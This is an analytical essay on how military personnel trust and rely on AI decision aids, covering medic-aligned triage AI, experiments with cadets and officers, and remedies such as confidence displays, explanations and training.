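M is the average of the two profiles, and KL is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 when the profiles are identical and 1 when they do not overlap, so a lower figure means closer alignment.

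Because the measure compares overall profiles, it can show perfect alignment between two decision-makers who disagree about many individual patients. As a simplified example, suppose a medic favours the blameless patient in 20% of her choices. An AI that does so in 30% of its choices has a divergence of about 0.01 from her, and one that does so in 80% has a divergence of about 0.28. An AI that does so in 20% has a divergence of 0, even if it favours the blameless patient in entirely different cases than she does.

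### What the medics preferred

DARPA gave the evaluation to CACI, a contractor that was not responsible for building the AI. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, presents the American results, but the listed researchers include staff of companies that profiled the medics and built the AI. The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and report results for 64.

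The researchers measured each participant's attributes and used them to select the closest and most distant targets for the AI to imitate. Each participant then saw decisions by an aligned AI, a misaligned AI and a baseline AI with no target, and rated their trust in each decision-maker. In this experiment, the alignment score measured the relationship between the participant's own choices in the assessment and the AI's decisions.

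Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of 0.22 when the AI matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when it matched them on several. Alignment therefore accounts for about 5% of the variance in trust ratings. Because the researchers controlled what the AI did, they have better evidence than a survey would provide that alignment caused the difference. But they showed people the closest and most distant matches, which probably made the correlation larger than it would be among the AIs a medic might ordinarily encounter.

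When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time. This result and the weak correlation can both be right, because some people rate everything high and others rate everything low. Those habits add a lot of variation to the ratings but disappear when the same person compares two AIs directly. The 85% is therefore stronger evidence than the correlation that medics noticed the resemblance and liked it.

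Even a medic who thought both AIs were dangerous had to pick one and could not keep the decision, so the figure does not show that participants would have delegated to either AI if they had been free to refuse. The figure is also easy to confuse with one of the programme's targets. Kitware, which built some of the AI, reports in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that DARPA wants to raise the share of decisions that people delegate from 60% to 85% as the programme moves on to cybersecurity. Reaching that target is worthwhile only if the AI deserves the extra trust.

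McVay and colleagues also tested participants in virtual reality, where they could deal with casualties more freely than in a written scenario. The attributes predicted, among other things, whom people treated first and whom they evacuated. This is encouraging because a profile that predicted only answers to similar written questions would be of little use on a battlefield. The researchers do not report effect sizes, so the profiles might predict behaviour well or only slightly better than chance.

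The British trials took place in October 2025 at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a similar procedure. Researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. The attributes included merit focus, affiliation focus, the number of lives a decision would save and the survivors' quality of life. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "medic" that was either aligned or misaligned with them, and said whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

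Dstl published this description in March 2026 without results, and appears to have published none since. The trials therefore can't yet confirm the American findings or show whether British medics respond differently. Even with results, a comparison would need care, because two of the four attributes Dstl lists differ from the American ones.

Hiding the AI's identity prevents participants' opinions of AI from affecting their judgement, so a preference for the aligned medic must come from its decisions. DARPA planned its own evaluation in the same way, with decisions by a human professional mixed in for comparison. But soldiers in the field will know they are dealing with a machine, and may trust it more or less for that reason. A blinded trial cannot measure these effects, known as automation bias and algorithm aversion. Telling half the participants about the AI at the start would show how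 much that knowledge matters.

### Resemblance and reliability

Someone who makes the same choices as the medic is not necessarily good at the job. If the medic tends to underestimate internal bleeding, an AI that copies her decisions may copy that mistake, and she will have little reason to notice it because the AI's choices look right to her. Matching the AI to its user also makes it less useful as a second opinion, because the two will seldom disagree when disagreement would help.

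*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person deciding whether to delegate to an AI should weigh how far it shares her values against how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it has available. Suppose one AI shares a medic's priorities in 95% of cases but reads the injuries correctly in only 80%, while a second shares her priorities in 80% of cases and reads the injuries correctly in 98%. If these failings are unrelated and either one spoils a decision, the first AI makes the decision she would want in 76% of cases and the second in 78%. She would do slightly better with the second, but she would probably choose the first if a trial tested only alignment.

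The figures are invented, and the gap between them is small. But In the Moment's published results include no measure of medical mistakes, so she could not tell from them which of these AIs she was dealing with.

### Who may go first

Some preferences that make an AI resemble its user may be unlawful to act on. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, which protects wounded and sick members of armed forces, allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first and forbids adverse distinctions based on nationality. A medic who treats a lightly wounded comrade before a badly wounded enemy violates the article. An AI with the same affiliation focus would make the same choice and score well for alignment because of it.

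Merit focus can conflict with the rule in the same way. *ALIGN* (2025) describes software for steering a language model towards chosen attributes. In one of its cases, the two casualties are a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The baseline system treats the thief first because his injuries are more serious. The aligned system, instructed to favour the morally deserving, treats the other person first, citing greater "moral merit". Article 12 does not cover an ordinary thief, but if he were a wounded enemy soldier, only the baseline's choice would comply with the rule. A medic who also favoured the morally deserving might well trust the aligned system more.

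The objection is weaker when the injuries are equally urgent, as in Dstl's example for affiliation focus, because medical need does not settle who goes first. Choosing between two soldiers of the same army by unit may be unfair, but it is much less serious than passing over an enemy. If one of the patients is an enemy, the ban on distinctions by nationality still makes loyalty a doubtful way to break the tie.

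Designers are not obliged to build a measured preference into a machine. DARPA assigned one part of the programme to provide legal, moral and ethical expertise, and a designer could require the AI to follow medical urgency first and use a medic's attributes only to settle ties. To show that this works, researchers would have to report how often the aligned AI departed from the order of urgency. McVay and colleagues' results do not include that figure. The figure would matter even more in a coalition hospital, where, without the urgency rule, a Canadian patient's place in the queue might depend on whether the AI had a British or an American medic's profile.

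DARPA answers the charge that it neglects accuracy mainly by arguing that some triage choices have no agreed right answer. This is a good reply for choices such as whether to save one severely wounded patient or several with moderate wounds. Medics disagree about these even when they agree on the facts, so marking either answer wrong would only record the examiner's opinion. In such cases, the AI could plausibly follow the priorities of the medic who has to answer for the decision.

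DARPA originally described a broader comparison, borrowed from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ, so researchers accept a computer's line if it falls within the range of lines that experts draw. In triage, the same test would at least expose an AI whose choices no trusted medic would make. Matching an AI to one medic doesn't ensure this, because that medic's own choices may be unusual.

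Even when a medical decision has no right answer, it depends on facts that are the same whatever the medic's values, such as whether a patient's airway is blocked or how much blood is left in the store. Researchers could therefore plant a few obvious medical mistakes in the aligned AI's decisions, such as treating a broken finger before a blocked airway, and offer medics a less similar AI that makes none. If medics still delegated to the AI that resembled them, alignment would be leading them to trust it more than its performance justified.

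## How often military users follow wrong advice or reject right advice

The published results from DASH and In the Moment do not show how often anyone followed wrong advice. Other experiments come closer to measuring this by using simpler tasks, where researchers decide beforehand which advice will be right. Only some of these experiments tested military personnel.

### AI experience in nine countries

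In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries on the aircraft task that the West Point cadets later did. The countries were the United States, the UK, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten test rounds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. In one of the nine conditions, participants received no advice.

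Participants changed their answers 23% of the time after receiving advice. Horowitz and Kahn focused on how this varied with AI background, an index of people's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. After advice from an AI, the predicted chance of a change was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% for those with the highest. They conclude that novices tend towards algorithm aversion, people with a little knowledge tend towards automation bias, and the most experienced rely on AI about as much as they should.

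The figures do not quite support this, because they include every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A rise from 20% to 25% could mean more automation bias, less algorithm aversion or both. An appendix to the study has better evidence. Among participants who had done badly during practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background were improvements, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that people with more AI background are better at judging when to follow advice, at least among those who are weak at the task.

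It is also unclear how much knowledge is dangerous. The raw averages peak at about 0.2 on the index, close to the typical participant's score. The fitted curve, based on the published coefficients, peaks at about 0.42, which is higher than three-quarters of participants scored. A training officer therefore could not tell whether a short course on AI would move her students towards the peak or past it.

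All the participants were civilians. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little, because identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel and there is no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The West Point study gives a reason to doubt that civilians and military personnel would do it the same way.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to do the same task for a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed it. The researchers compared these 236 cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

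In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages are low partly because the totals appear to include trials in which the advice was right. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These rates are better estimates of how often wrong advice will mislead people.

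Kahn and colleagues also classify 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's as algorithm aversion, and conclude that the two groups were equally reluctant to accept right advice. The trial counts suggest that these percentages measure something else. Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers advice that contradicted the participant's first answer. Because the advice was right at random half the time, it should have contradicted the first answer in only about half of trials. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 trials with AI advice and about 262 where it contradicted the first answer. The published total is 516. The public's total is also about twice as large as it should be.

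The count therefore seems to include people who already agreed with the right advice. For example, an officer has not rejected advice if she identifies an aircraft as hostile, the aid gives the same answer and she keeps hers.

The estimates in this table are rough corrections that do not come from Kahn and colleagues. They are based on the assumptions that half the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice, 77% for cadets and 52% for the public.

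| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all trials counted (published) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice when the advice was wrong (published prediction) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched to wrong advice after a right first answer (estimate) | 10% | 35% |
| "Algorithm aversion" (published) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Kept a wrong first answer despite right advice (estimate) | 51% | 80% |

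The test rounds had time limits and the practice rounds did not, so first answers were probably less accurate in the test than in practice. The drop was probably larger for the cadets, who had been more accurate in practice. If the cadets' first answers were right only 65% of the time, they kept a wrong answer despite right advice in about 68% of cases. The two groups would look equally averse to the AI's advice only if the cadets' accuracy had dropped almost to the public's. Kahn and colleagues could settle this with their own data by counting only the trials where the participant and the AI disagreed.

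### Were the cadets better calibrated?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets' trust in AI is better calibrated, and suggest that military education and exposure to AI may be the reason. If the estimates above are roughly right, the cadets did rely on advice more selectively than the public did, and the evidence for calibrated reliance is stronger than it appears from the published aversion figures. It is much less certain that education and exposure explain the difference.

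The cadets may have been better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so many of them had little basis for judging any advice. People who can tell aircraft apart by their wing tips can look again when the AI disagrees, but others can only take the advice or ignore it. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill, because nearly one in five people who guessed every time would get at least four right.

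The results offer little evidence that AI education made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice. Cadets scored much higher than the public on the index of AI background, at 0.41 against 0.25. But in the analysis of wrong advice, people with higher scores were no less likely to follow it, and attitudes to AI made no detectable difference. Something else seems to have protected the cadets, perhaps their selection for the academy, their military training or the effort they put into a task set by their course director. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to the army. The public came from nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets answered in 2025.

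The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it was not (4.6%), while the public's rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The text of the study puts the overall rates at 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, but its tables give 14% and 23%, so the gap between the groups is more reliable than the exact figures.) Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. The habit is sensible, but it could not help the cadets here, because the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other. A coalition soldier with the same habit would be relying on her ally's description of its tests, and would be as badly misled if that description were false.

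Defense One (2026) reports one hypothesis that the pressures of battle would make military users more inclined to trust faulty advice. The cadets' low error rate doesn't count against this hypothesis, because they faced a time limit but none of the other pressures of battle. The design also couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to correct an answer without first receiving advice.

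### Australian cadets and video labels

A cadet who sees only a still picture may need advice more than a soldier watching events unfold. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each cadet played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In each clip a stranger appeared, holding an object such as a rifle or a camera. The cadet could shoot by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

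Some clips carried labels like those object-recognition software produces, and the researchers made some of them wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on how often cadets decided correctly.

The cadets made many mistakes that a correct label might have prevented. In the sharper footage of one series of clips, the published coefficients imply that they decided correctly about nine times in ten when the stranger held a rifle but only about three times in ten when he held a camera. This estimate assumes an ordinary logistic model with the clips' other features at their average. If the labels had no effect, the cadets were ignoring useful advice as well as bad advice, so their resistance to the wrong labels doesn't show good judgement.

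The labels may still have had some effect. With so few participants, the margin of error on the effect of a correct label is around 10 percentage points in either direction. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, so the cadets may have disregarded every label. The labels named an object but left the gunner to work out what the person holding it intended, so they may have seemed less relevant to the decision than a recommendation to shoot or hold fire would have.

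### Military personnel and strike decisions

The largest experimental study with military users is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of an AI aid used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They report strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, and less aversion when the aid explained its recommendations.

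This is more realistic than judging the shape of a wing, but "aversion" may mean something different here. According to a reader's summary posted under the abstract, both experiments compared recommendations from AI with recommendations from human analysts. If so, personnel preferred to hear the same thing from a person, which does not show that they rejected strikes they should have approved. There is often no agreed right answer about whether to accept a given risk to civilians, and an officer who hesitates over a machine's recommendation when many lives are at stake may be behaving well. Researchers could call that hesitation a mistake only in cases where the target was plainly lawful and correctly identified.

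For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed a more senior group, officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. They assessed hypothetical systems whose features varied at random, a conjoint design that lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature. Officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise and under some human control, and when there was international oversight. In a commentary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a near-equal power.

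Lushenko interprets his survey results as contradicting the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. The results show that officers place conditions on trusting AI, but the survey gave them no advice, so it could not test whether they would defer to it. The West Point comparison also suggests that what officers say about trust only loosely predicts what they do.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

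In all these experiments, participants dealt with one adviser at a time. A planning staff may use several, and may not learn for hours whether a plan worked. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied how people respond to failure in that situation. They analysed data from 26 civilian video-game players, each of whom commanded one side in six simulated naval battles.

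A player had five aircraft to divide between defending an aircraft carrier and attacking the enemy's carrier. Each minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend, and another recommended how many should attack. A battle lasted up to seven minutes, and the final score appeared at the end.

The defensive adviser hurt players' scores more. It recommended sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, but players who sent them later and more gradually tended to score higher. The timing of the attack affected scores much less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they didn't change their defence. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players had trouble working out which adviser's recommendations had led to the poor result.

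The evidence for misplaced blame is indirect because the researchers inferred it from what players changed. A player who holds aircraft back after a defeat may only be feeling cautious. The battles also differed in difficulty, so some players may have lost despite choosing well. The researchers also asked players after every game how much they trusted each adviser. Those answers would be a much better test, but they have not been analysed.

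Still, the problem is likely to be worse in a real headquarters, where the enemy, the weather and other units all affect the result. The Air Force's May 2026 experiment, for example, linked three programs, each building on the output of the one before. If a staff blames the third program for the first one's mistakes, it will start to reject right advice from the third and keep following wrong advice from the first.

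### Differences between countries

Allied laboratories would like to know whether officers from different countries, such as Britain and Japan, rely on the same aid differently. Horowitz and Kahn used nationality only to adjust the other results of their survey, and do not report how often people in each country changed their answers. Their data could be used to compare countries. With 1,000 people in each country, a gap of about four percentage points between two countries would be too large to put down to chance. The comparison would still describe civilians, and the survey did not cover Canada or New Zealand.

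Experiments on different nations' forces cannot fill the gap, because the tasks and measures have so little in common.

| Study | Participants | Task | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 civilians in nine countries | Telling friendly from enemy aircraft in pictures | Any change of answer after advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets, 702 civilians | The same | Changes to wrong answers on an AI's advice |
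| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Shooting or holding fire in short video clips | Correct decisions with right, wrong or no labels |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Decisions about strikes | Responses to a replica targeting aid |
| Lushenko | Senior US officers | Assessing hypothetical AI systems | Stated trust |
| Parakh and Feigh | 26 civilian video-game players | Dividing aircraft between attack and defence | Changes of strategy after good and bad games |

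The Israelis' aversion and the American cadets' low rate of following wrong advice might reflect differences in nation, rank or task, since approving a strike is different from identifying an aircraft. Lushenko cites a study by Miron and colleagues in which senior British officers' attitudes to military AI depended on largely the same factors as the Americans'. That is mildly encouraging for allies, though it concerns officers' stated attitudes rather than their behaviour. A direct comparison would need officers from several nations to do the same task with the same advice.

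### From experiments to operations

These results suggest that military users tend to favour their own judgement when they can check the evidence themselves and the stakes are clear, but it would be unsafe to assume that they will do so on duty. The advice in the West Point study was wrong half the time, and in the easier rounds an attentive cadet could notice this by checking the picture. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An aid that is right 95% of the time could therefore mislead officers in well over 8.3% of the cases where it is wrong.

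Commanders also decide how much freedom the user has. Press accounts of Israeli officers approving an algorithm's targets within seconds seem to conflict with the aversion reported in *Black Box Warfare*. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later Washington Post reporting, think those accounts were probably wrong and that the use of the system reflected the minimum confidence in a target that commanders would accept. If so, the number of wrong targets approved would have depended more on the commanders' threshold than on any individual officer's scepticism. An experiment in which each participant decides freely and alone cannot measure the effect of such a threshold.

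The number of errors officers act on also depends on how much advice they receive. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes between how these aids affect people's responses to recommendations and how they affect the number of targets a force can find and attack. Suppose an aid is wrong about 5% of targets and officers follow 8% of its wrong advice. They will act on four errors in 1,000 recommendations. If the aid lets the same headquarters handle 10,000 recommendations, they will act on 40 errors, and would still act on 20 if they followed wrong advice half as often.

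## What improves calibrated reliance

A trial team that finds officers following wrong advice can change the display, the order of work, the training or the system itself. Most of these changes make users more sceptical, which leads to worse decisions when the advice is right. Suppose an aid labels 90 of every 100 aircraft correctly, and officers decide correctly after 95% of its right labels and 30% of its wrong ones. If a new display changes these rates to 92% and 50%, officers make an average of two more correct decisions per 100 aircraft when the aid is wrong but 2.7 fewer when it is right, so the team performs slightly worse. With an aid this accurate, a one-point drop in officers' accuracy after right labels cancels a nine-point gain after wrong ones.

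Almost all the evidence on these remedies comes from civilians, even where an army laboratory ran the experiment. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experimental papers with 19,774 participants. Eleven of the papers concerned healthcare and only five or six concerned defence (the review's text and table differ). One of the defence papers, by Horowitz and Kahn, surveyed civilians.

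### Displayed confidence

A confidence display shows a probability beside each label so that the officer can accept high-confidence labels and check the others. It helps only if the probabilities match how often the labels are correct. Suppose an aid labels ten aircraft as hostile, each with 80% confidence. The confidence is accurate if eight are hostile, but the aid is overconfident if only six are. The display looks the same in both cases. If the officer would get seven of the ten right on her own, accepting every label gains her one right answer in the first case and loses her one in the second.

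Ten labels are too few to test whether an aid's confidence is well calibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated aid that reports 80% confidence in each label would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. Evaluators need hundreds of labels at each confidence level, collected under the conditions in which the aid will be used.

A matching hit rate is also not enough. An aid that displays 80% beside every label gives the officer no help in choosing which ones to check. Another aid might display 100% beside five labels, all of them right, and 60% beside five more, three of them right. It also gets eight out of ten, but she now knows where to look. The Brier score measures this difference:

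Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better. Of the two aids, the first scores 0.16 and the second scores 0.12.

In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) at the US Army Research Laboratory used this score to check the confidence figures they showed to people online. In the first experiment, 445 participants read descriptions of 40 individuals and predicted, for example, whether a student would pass a course. One group had no AI, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. The third group was the most accurate, though its lead over the second was small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The picture did not significantly increase the time participants took.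 In a second experiment with 600 people, four ways of drawing the uncertainty worked about equally well.

Only 7 of the 148 people who saw the AI's uncertainty did better than the AI, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw only its predictions. Nearly everyone would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. The participants had the same information as the AI, so an officer with a radio or a second sensor may have more to contribute. But the officer would also have worse confidence figures. Marusich and colleagues used the known right answers to make sure their figures were good, and they warn that their method would be "reckless and naive" without those answers.

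Inaccurate confidence figures can remove much of the benefit of AI advice. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to name the city in a photograph, see an AI's suggestion, and answer again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Its advice raised participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its stated confidence matched its accuracy, by 7.2 when its confidence was too high and by 6.5 when it was too low. People with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice more often (41% against 28%), and only 26% of them noticed the overconfidence.

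In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about any mismatch and gave them feedback after each practice question. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and they followed incorrect advice less often. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before, and rejected correct advice more often. Overall they did no better than people without the warning. Engineers would therefore do better to correct the figures than to warn users about them.

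Language models often express doubt in words, which are harder to calibrate than numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, so each phrase may have had only about 25 responses, and chance may explain part of the gap between the last two phrases, which mean nearly the same thing. Still, people attach different probabilities to the same words, so Marusich, Files and colleagues suggest using numbers when precision matters in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the Army laboratory. A coalition staff has even more reason to use numbers, because some of its members are working in a second language.

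The position paper also proposes showing where the doubt comes from, such as incomplete, inconsistent or corrupt data. That would help an officer decide what to do next. She can wait for an incomplete radar track to fill in, but if the data may be corrupt, she needs another sensor.

### Explanations

An explanation gives the aid's reasons so that the user can notice a bad one, but people often treat the presence of reasons as a sign that the advice is good. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which 92 radiologists read breast scans with an AI's help. Heatmaps, which mark the areas the AI based its assessment on, improved accuracy when the AI was right and encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists probably looked at the marked areas and neglected the rest. Across all cases, the heatmaps made no significant difference.

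Changing the length of explanations has not solved the problem. In other studies in the review, complex explanations increased the mental load on people choosing job candidates, while very simple ones misled psychiatrists the most when the AI was wrong.

The lower aversion that explanations produced among Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* is likewise an improvement only where the recommendations were right.

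### Evidence that users can check

Explanations work better when they make the advice easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking took less effort than doing the task alone. The task was solving mazes, where tracing a route can be much easier than finding one.

Similarly, if a planning aid routes tanks across a bridge, a link to its load rating lets the planner check in seconds whether the bridge can hold them. A paragraph about the route's speed will not help her notice that the bridge is too weak.

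Such links matter more with language models, because their wrong answers can be as fluent as their right ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people did quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model that researchers had seeded with plausible misinformation. People who over-relied on it copied whole paragraphs, did not read the task properly and sometimes accepted false information even after hesitating, while those who relied on it less read the task carefully. This does not prove that making people read carefully would protect them, since careful readers may differ in other ways. But a headquarters could log copying and skipped sources to spot over-reliance before a bad plan fails.

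Users also need a reason to check the system's output. In a study by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people selected job candidates with an AI dashboard. Those who had learned that the system might make errors checked more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect. Romeo and Conti found little general support for accountability as a remedy for over-reliance, so reminding officers that the decision is theirs will probably not help commanders much.

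This remedy fails when the evidence comes from the same faulty source as the advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no independent information, so a clearer view of the Patriot's own data might not have changed their minds.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can also force users to think before accepting advice by making them answer first, delaying the advice, or showing it only on request. Buçinca and colleagues tested all three designs on 199 people choosing substitute ingredients for meals. According to Romeo and Conti, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, and worked about as well as explanations when the advice was right. However, participants found them more demanding, and preferred and trusted the simpler systems that helped them less. Soldiers who dislike having to answer first may enter anything to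 make the advice appear.

The benefit is also unreliable. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias in judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs did worst with people who do not enjoy demanding thinking. In the ingredient study, people who do enjoy it benefited most.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. Cabitza and colleagues tested 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists, comparing advice shown before the doctors' first answer with advice shown after it. Seeing the advice first made the doctors more accurate overall, but also more influenced by wrong advice. Doctors who answered first tended to keep their own answer when the AI's differed and to become complacent when it matched. Answering first therefore suits an aid about as accurate as its user better than a much more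 accurate one, because a stubborn user rejects more correct advice from the more accurate aid.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three small changes to language-model advice. Its 397 participants answered law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with the advice. The researchers added a reminder to verify the answer, highlighted uncertain words, or removed the final answer so that users had to work it out from the argument. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people also rejected more correct advice.

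The highlighting turned words red when the model had given them a log probability below −1, or a probability of less than about 37%. This measures uncertainty about the next word, which can differ from uncertainty about the facts. The model might divide its probability between "roughly" and "about" and still give a high probability to a false claim about the bridge. Users also learn to ignore a warning that appears every time, which weakens the reminder.

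### Ten seconds to decide

An officer who has ten seconds to decide cannot use a check that takes thirty. She may not even have time to answer before reading the label. If she needs six seconds to form a view and five to read the label and reconsider, the process takes eleven seconds.

Time pressure also increases the effect of the advice. Cao and colleagues varied how much time 40 people had for a problem before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. According to Romeo and Conti, people with less time afterwards moved closer to the suggestion, while those with more time beforehand trusted their own judgement more. These effects were weaker in a spatial reasoning task, so they may also vary between military tasks. When the total is fixed at ten seconds, more time before the label appears means less time after it, so a trial would have to find the best split.

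A unit can save slow checks for the cases that need them. If 100 labels arrive in an hour, a thirty-second check on each takes 50 minutes, but checking only the ten with the lowest confidence takes five. This works only if the confidence figures are good, because a wrong label with high confidence won't be checked. A staff with an hour to review a course of action has time for several of these remedies at once. The air-defence officer has only ten seconds, so most of her protection has to come from training. The uncertainty display is one of the few remedies that might fit that limit, although the Army laboratory's participants were not working under it.

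### Practice with known errors

An officer can learn when to doubt the aid by practising on cases where the trainers know it is wrong and getting the right answer immediately. The position paper by Marusich and colleagues describes two experiments in which feedback improved people's use of uncertainty displays. In the first, participants made choices based on when a bus might arrive. In the second, they combined uncertain estimates of a location, and the improvement carried over to displays they had not practised with. They may have learned to read such displays or just got better at the task. In a follow-up with a very different display, people who had practised were faster than others but no more accurate.

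Trainers have to decide how often the aid should be wrong. At a realistic error rate of 5%, an officer will see about 20 errors in 400 aircraft labels. Checking those labels at ten seconds each takes a little over an hour, plus time for feedback. Reviewing 400 plans at an hour each would take too long, so trainers would have to plant extra faults and risk making the aid seem worse than it is.

The order in which people see a system's errors also affects how they rely on it. In a study of 116 people by Nourani and colleagues, those who saw the system's strengths first relied on it more and made more mistakes than those who saw its weaknesses first, although the second group underestimated the system. Mixing successes and failures from the start seems safer. Trainers should also look at individual results. The National Academies report describes studies in which people split into two groups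 by level of trust after a highly reliable system failed. A class with moderate average trust may therefore include some officers who still accept everything and others who have stopped using the aid.

Not all feedback helps people rely on automation appropriately. In an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, cited by Romeo and Conti, 160 undergraduates managed simulated uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser. Feedback on how well their trust was calibrated did not help them recognise wrong advice. Showing an officer which feature of an aircraft an automated aid had missed might help more, because the officer would know what to look for next time.

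The US Army has begun to collect evidence from soldiers. In one live exercise, Mezzacappa and colleagues divided 18 soldiers into three groups that used a drone to drop training rounds with different levels of success. The soldiers' answers to trust questionnaires could show how failures change their trust. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and the published account gives no results from it.

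### Teaching AI or teaching the job

There is little reason to expect a short AI course to stop officers accepting false alarms, since people with more AI background did not rely on AI more appropriately in the West Point study. In theory, general AI education should help by showing people that a system can fail on cases unlike its training data. Romeo and Conti conclude that people with more AI knowledge do rely on it more appropriately, but they base this largely on Horowitz and Kahn's survey, whose main measure counted good and bad changes of answer together.

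There is better evidence that knowledge of the task itself helps. Kücking and colleagues studied 210 nurses and physicians and found that those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with an AI's wrong assessments of wounds. Dikmen and Burns found that students relied less on an AI's wrong predictions about loans when they were given relevant knowledge about lending.

Expertise makes people less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it does not fully protect them. Dratsch and colleagues gave an AI's suggestions to 27 radiologists reading breast scans. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An air force would probably gain more from an extra day of training in aircraft recognition than from a day of lectures on machine learning, but it should still expect its best officers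 to make mistakes when the aid does.

### Joint training

In co-learning, the user and the system train together and both adapt. The officer learns where the aid is weak, and the aid learns from her corrections or changes how much it does without her. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, built a mathematical model of this process. One of its equations sets how fast the AI's authority, U, changes:

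rate of change of U = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

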